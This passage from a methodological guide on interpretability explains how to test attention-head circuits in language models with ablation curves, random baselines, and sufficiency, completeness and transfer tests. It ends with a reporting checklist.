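| Unfamiliar activations | Either | Zero or positive | Negative |
| Sampling noise | Either | Often still negative on the same prompts | Zero or positive on average |

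The new prompts have to differ from the held-out prompts that revealed the fall, because reusing those would reproduce the same noise even with another ablation method. New prompts from the same template test whether the fall was noise, and prompts from new templates also test whether the opposition is general, so the two sets of results are better reported separately.

When a reversal disappears under mean ablation, it may have been an artefact of zeroing, or mean ablation may be too weak, as in the pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*. The researcher can check whether the earlier removals still do substantial harm under mean ablation. If they do, an artefact is the better explanation.

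When a head's individual effect is positive but its marginal harm is reliably negative, the researcher still has to find which earlier removal is responsible. They can restore the earlier heads one at a time and remeasure the marginal harm each time. If restoring a head makes the marginal harm positive, the two heads interact. When the harm falls at the eleventh head, this takes 20 runs, two for each of the ten earlier heads. This method can miss cases where several earlier heads are interchangeable, and restoring those heads as a group would be more informative.

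The fall of 0.440 in the IOI curve is easy to classify. Removing the negative name movers from the intact model has a strongly negative effect. When they are removed after the name movers, their marginal harm is −0.440 under mean ablation and −0.654 under zero ablation. The prompts cover eight forms, and Wang and colleagues had already found, using their own prompts, that both heads write against the correct name.

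### Whether opposing heads belong to the circuit

Wang and colleagues included the negative name movers in their 26-head circuit. They also tested a simpler circuit that omitted both these heads and the backup heads. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the simpler circuit scored within 0.1 logits of the full model, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Matching the full model's score is therefore not a good way to decide which heads belong, because the effects of omitting heads that raise the score and heads that lower it can cancel out. When Wang and colleagues removed further groups of heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the simpler circuit did much worse.

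Whether the negative name movers belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If it is supposed to explain the model's actual score, they belong, because they change that score on ordinary IOI prompts. Harm should then rise as the researcher removes the supporting heads and fall over the last two removals, which are the negative name movers. The harm from removing the entire circuit is not a useful summary in this case, because removing all five heads (the name movers and negative name movers) left the score slightly higher than before, which could suggest that the model needs none of them.

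If the circuit explains only how the model gets the right answer, the negative name movers do not belong in it. The monotonicity prediction then covers the other 24 heads, and any reliable fall in harm as they are ablated counts against it. The negative name movers still affect this curve, because they suppress the right answer less as the name movers are ablated, which hides most of the harm. A second curve with the negative name movers ablated throughout would show how much harm is hidden. Its random baseline should also have them ablated, and harm should be measured from the model's score with only the negative name movers ablated.

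For most purposes, it makes sense to include opposing heads in the description of the circuit but test them separately. The supporting heads should produce a rising curve. Removing the opposing heads from the intact model should improve the score more than removing random heads does.

Researchers should use the discovery prompts to decide which heads are opposing, and count a head as opposing only if its individual effect is reliably below zero. A head whose effect has an unclear sign should stay in the rising part of the test. If researchers could reclassify a head after seeing it cause a dip in the held-out curve, they could make any circuit pass.

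## What a passed test supports and which tests to add

A circuit passes the test if, on held-out prompts, harm rises at every dose, within the tolerance, and stays above the layer-matched baseline. The researcher can then claim that the ranked heads jointly matter more to the score than comparable heads do, for this model, this kind of prompt and this ablation method. Stronger claims need other tests, because the heads might not be enough to produce the behaviour, other heads might also produce it, and the curve doesn't show what any of them compute.

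### How far the basic claim reaches

Huang ranks causal claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (a simple classifier can read the information from a component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Huang classifies the result for the five copying heads in GPT-2 small as an intervention effect because the heads were not reliably task-specific.

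The choice of prompts can narrow the claim that a passed test supports. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that lead a model to continue "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. For each model, they kept only the 45% to 50% of prompt pairs that it handled correctly, and they searched for the circuit on pairs with a clear margin. This is standard practice, but the resulting circuits describe how the models handle prompts they get right. The circuits also carried over unevenly to related animacy tasks.

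A circuit may also be particular to one training run. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied 50 trained copies of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that estimates motion. All 50 have the same wiring. Dhawan silenced the output of two groups of motion-detecting cells and counted how many of eight test clips still gave roughly the same motion estimate. At most two clips did in 40 of the copies, but six did in two others, so those two copies depended far less on the silenced cells than most.

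### Sufficiency: keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

To show that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, the researcher has to keep the circuit and ablate everything else. A ranking of heads by individual effect predicts the result of this test poorly, because each effect was measured with the rest of the model intact.

Dhawan's experiments show how large the gap can be. They ablated classes of connection between cell types in flyvis, rather than heads. There are only 604 classes, so Dhawan could ablate each one individually, rank them by their true effects, keep the top k and set the rest to zero. A set passed if it reproduced the intact model's motion estimate on at least six of the eight clips, with the direction within 45° and the size between half and twice the original. Across ten copies of the model, the median number of classes needed was 320, with a range from 160 to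 all 604. The reported sizes suggest that Dhawan doubled k at each step, so the true median could be well below 320, but even 160 is more than a quarter of the classes. A greedy search that added classes one at a time found no passing set of up to 60 in any of the ten copies.

Zeroing hundreds of connections disrupts the network much more than zeroing one, so a circuit can fail this test because the rest of the network no longer works normally. A less disruptive replacement can make the test too easy. When Dhawan replaced each ablated connection's current with its average over the same clip, the greedy search found passing sets in 16 of 20 cases, with a median size of only 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the other 13 could not have carried the stimulus through the network. The average currents differed from clip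 to clip, so the replacement values supplied information about the stimulus.

Averages from other clips avoid this leak, and Dhawan used them for the main mean-ablation results. For language models, averages over prompts with different answers also avoid it. Li and Subramani took their averages from altered versions of each task's prompts. One can check for a leak simply by running the sufficiency test with an empty circuit. If the model still scores above chance with every component replaced, the replacement values are leaking the answer.

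The pass mark needs an upper limit as well as a lower one, because removing most of a network can amplify its output many times over. In another of Dhawan's tests, a set passed if it produced more than 80% of the intact output on one clip. Sets of two to eight connections met this standard, yet reproduced at most two of the eight clips under the stricter rule.

A researcher testing a circuit of attention heads must also decide whether to keep the MLP blocks. The IOI circuit's 87% score was measured with every MLP block still working. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, used a more informative series of tests. It kept only the attention from two layers, then added MLP blocks, then tested the full proposed circuit, setting everything else to zero each time. If a head circuit fails alone but works with a few MLP blocks, the claim should include those blocks.

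A sufficiency test also needs a random baseline. Punzo and colleagues required their circuits to recover 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. This took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other three models. Random sets of the same size recovered 86 to 94 percentage points less, so neither a low threshold nor the number of connections explains the result.

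### Completeness: what remains after removal

A complete circuit includes every important route to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' strict definition requires that removing any group of the circuit's heads have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the full model. A 26-head circuit has about 67 million such groups, so researchers can test only a sample. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler test in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They remove the whole circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is the last point on a removal curve.

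Chen and colleagues also explain why neither this test nor a sufficiency test is enough alone. They describe circuits as combinations of AND gates (like heads in series), OR gates (like redundant heads) and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. In their example, the output is

(A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄).

If each gate contributes 1 when it is on, the intact score is 2. Three proposed circuits then give these results:

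| Proposed circuit | Score with only the circuit kept | Score with the circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 2 | 0 |

The first circuit passes the sufficiency test even though it omits A₄, a backup for A₃. The second passes the removal test even though it omits A₂, which A₁ needs to work. Only the full set passes both tests. A circuit can therefore be missing parts even when its removal curve reaches the floor, and researchers need both tests to find them.

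A model can also retain part of an ability even if it scores low after the circuit is removed. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, check for this by comparing its scores with the intact model's, prompt by prompt. The two scores should be independent if the circuit alone performed the task, and should vary together if the remaining components still do part of it.

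They applied this test to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, and only one, an induction circuit in a small model, passed. The circuits for IOI, for choosing a later year and for completing a Python docstring failed. Yet removing any one of the four did reliably more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. A circuit can therefore be clearly selective even if removing it leaves some of the task's information in the model.

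The independence test can fail a complete circuit or pass an incomplete one. Some prompts may be easier for every part of the model, for example because one name is more common, and this would produce a correlation even if the circuit were complete. Passing means only that the test found no dependence, which would also happen with too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their test misses a real dependence.

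When part of the behaviour survives ablation, the researcher can rank the remaining heads again with the circuit removed, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Adding heads makes the circuit more complete, but some may be unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little change in how well the circuit matched the model.

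### Role: moving activations to another prompt

Removing heads can show that they matter without showing what information they carry. A first step towards finding out is to restore a component's normal output in a damaged run and measure how much of the behaviour returns. This test can identify different components than removal does. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. It compared head 2 across layers and found that ablating it in layer 0 did the most harm, but restoring it in layer 6 repaired the most damage.

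Restoration on the same prompt still doesn't identify the head's role, because it puts back everything the head normally writes. A stricter test moves the head's output to a different prompt. Suppose a researcher thinks certain heads carry the instruction "find the largest number". The researcher records those heads' outputs on a prompt that asks for the largest of four numbers, then inserts them while the model runs on a prompt that asks for the smallest of the same four. If the claim is right, the model should choose the largest.

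The transfer test needs two controls. The first uses outputs from a prompt that asks for the same computation as the receiving prompt but differs in context or wording. If this changes the scores just as much, the heads carry general context rather than the instruction. The second uses outputs from a prompt with the same answer but a different computation, to test whether the heads just carry the answer.

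Researchers have tried this on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, comparing numbers, ordering dates and adding times. For each task, they chose five heads whose ablation harmed that task more than the others. They then selected eight cases (six individual heads and two sets of five) in which restoring the original outputs on the prompt's tokens repaired at least 70% of the damage.

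All eight failed the transfer test. In a Llama task about the properties of numbers, restoring one head repaired all of the damage from ablating it, but moving its output to another prompt changed the log-probability of the expected answer by only 0.001. In a Qwen task about times, moving one head's output raised that log-probability by 1.209. This head still failed because outputs from prompts that asked for the same computation as the receiving prompt raised it more, by 1.338.

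The heads may still carry an instruction despite these failures. The eight cases come from only five combinations of model and task, and a single head may be unable to override the others, which still carry the original instruction. In a positive control, adding a vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task unclear, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method can therefore detect a portable instruction in an easy setting, but perhaps not in the harder setting used to test the heads. A failed transfer justifies withholding the claim about the heads' role, but not the claim that they matter.

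A passed transfer test would show what information the heads carry, but not how they compute it. Explaining the computation takes a closer analysis, such as McDougall and colleagues' study of head 10.7.

### Rejecting a real circuit

The opposite error is to reject a circuit because its curve is flat or reversed. Redundant heads, compensation and opposing heads can produce such curves even when the model uses the circuit. When Shi and colleagues removed more and more connections from the IOI circuit, its match to the full model did not worsen steadily. They give the negative name movers as an example of the complexity behind this result.

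They also found that, for IOI and the later-year task, ablating the entire model changed the score less than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, but not when they set them to zero. A likely explanation is that replacing everything gives the model's ordinary output for the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit gives a mixture that moves the score further from its original value. Harm can therefore fall at high doses even when the circuit is real.

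However, researchers can blame almost any failed test on redundancy if they never have to identify the backup heads. A researcher who attributes a flat dose-response curve to backup heads should name those heads and predict that ablating them along with the circuit will reduce task performance more than ablating the circuit along with the same number of random heads. The researcher should then test this prediction on new prompts.

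A researcher can reasonably reject the circuit if removing it together with its suspected backups does no more harm than removing random sets of heads, and keeping only the circuit does not recover the behaviour. The experiment must also have been able to detect harm, which the researcher can check by confirming that ablating some other heads lowers the score on the same prompts. If the only failure is a dip in an otherwise selective curve, the researcher should give up the claim that every head supports the behaviour, but can still claim that the set matters.

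### A reporting checklist

Many of these choices can turn a failure into a pass if the researcher makes them after seeing the results. Dhawan wrote predictions into the experiment scripts before running them and reported the ones that failed. One failed prediction was that a greedy search would find a sufficient set within 30 connections. These records had no independent timestamp, so publishing a dated plan would be stronger evidence that the predictions came first.

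Before measuring the held-out curve, the researcher should record:

- **Hypothesis:** the model, the type of prompt, the score, the heads in the circuit, which of them should oppose the behaviour, and whether the claim is about importance, sufficiency, completeness or role.
- **Order:** the ranking from the discovery prompts, and whether it uses signed effects.
- **Doses:** every head count to test, and the largest dose that will count as evidence.
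- **Ablation:** the replacement value, any reference prompts, the token positions, a check that the hook removes the right head, and a second ablation method.
- **Controls:** the pool of random heads, the layer matching, the number of draws, and the control tasks.
- **Thresholds:** the largest acceptable dip, the smallest excess harm that matters, and the main significance test. For example, harm may never fall by more than 5% of its final value, and the area under the curve must exceed that of at least 95 of 99 layer-matched random orders.
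- **Follow-up:** which result would count as failure, which test comes next, and which unused prompts it will use.

The report should give the results at every dose, along with any failed predictions and departures from the plan. It should also include the per-prompt scores, random seeds and software versions, so that others can repeat the analysis. Huang saved the seeds and versions, reran all three experiments and got result files that were identical except for the timestamps.

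The next table gives the conclusion that each pattern allows and the most useful test to run next.

| Observed pattern | Permitted conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rises and exceeds the layer-matched baseline | The heads jointly matter more than comparable heads | Keep only the circuit, and measure control tasks |
| Harm rises but stays within the random range | The test found no selectivity | Test lower doses with more random draws |
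| Harm is selective, but control tasks suffer as much | The heads matter, but not specifically to this task | Broaden the claim, or ablate smaller units |
| Harm rises early, then stays flat | The later heads add no measured harm | Check for a floor, then keep each later head while removing its peers |
| Harm stays low, then rises sharply | The heads matter as a group | Freeze suspected backup heads and repeat the curve |
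| The curve is flat throughout | The test found no need for the heads | Remove suspected substitutes too, and keep the circuit alone |
| Harm falls at one step | Support from every head is unproven | Repeat that step with another ablation method and new prompts |
| Harm is selective, but some of the behaviour survives | The circuit is probably incomplete | Rank the remaining heads with the circuit removed |
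| Harm is selective, but the circuit fails alone | The heads matter, but sufficiency is unproven | Add MLP blocks or more heads, and try a gentler replacement |
| The circuit passes removal and sufficiency tests, but transfer fails | The heads matter and are sufficient, but their role is unknown | Transfer all the heads together, with a positive control |
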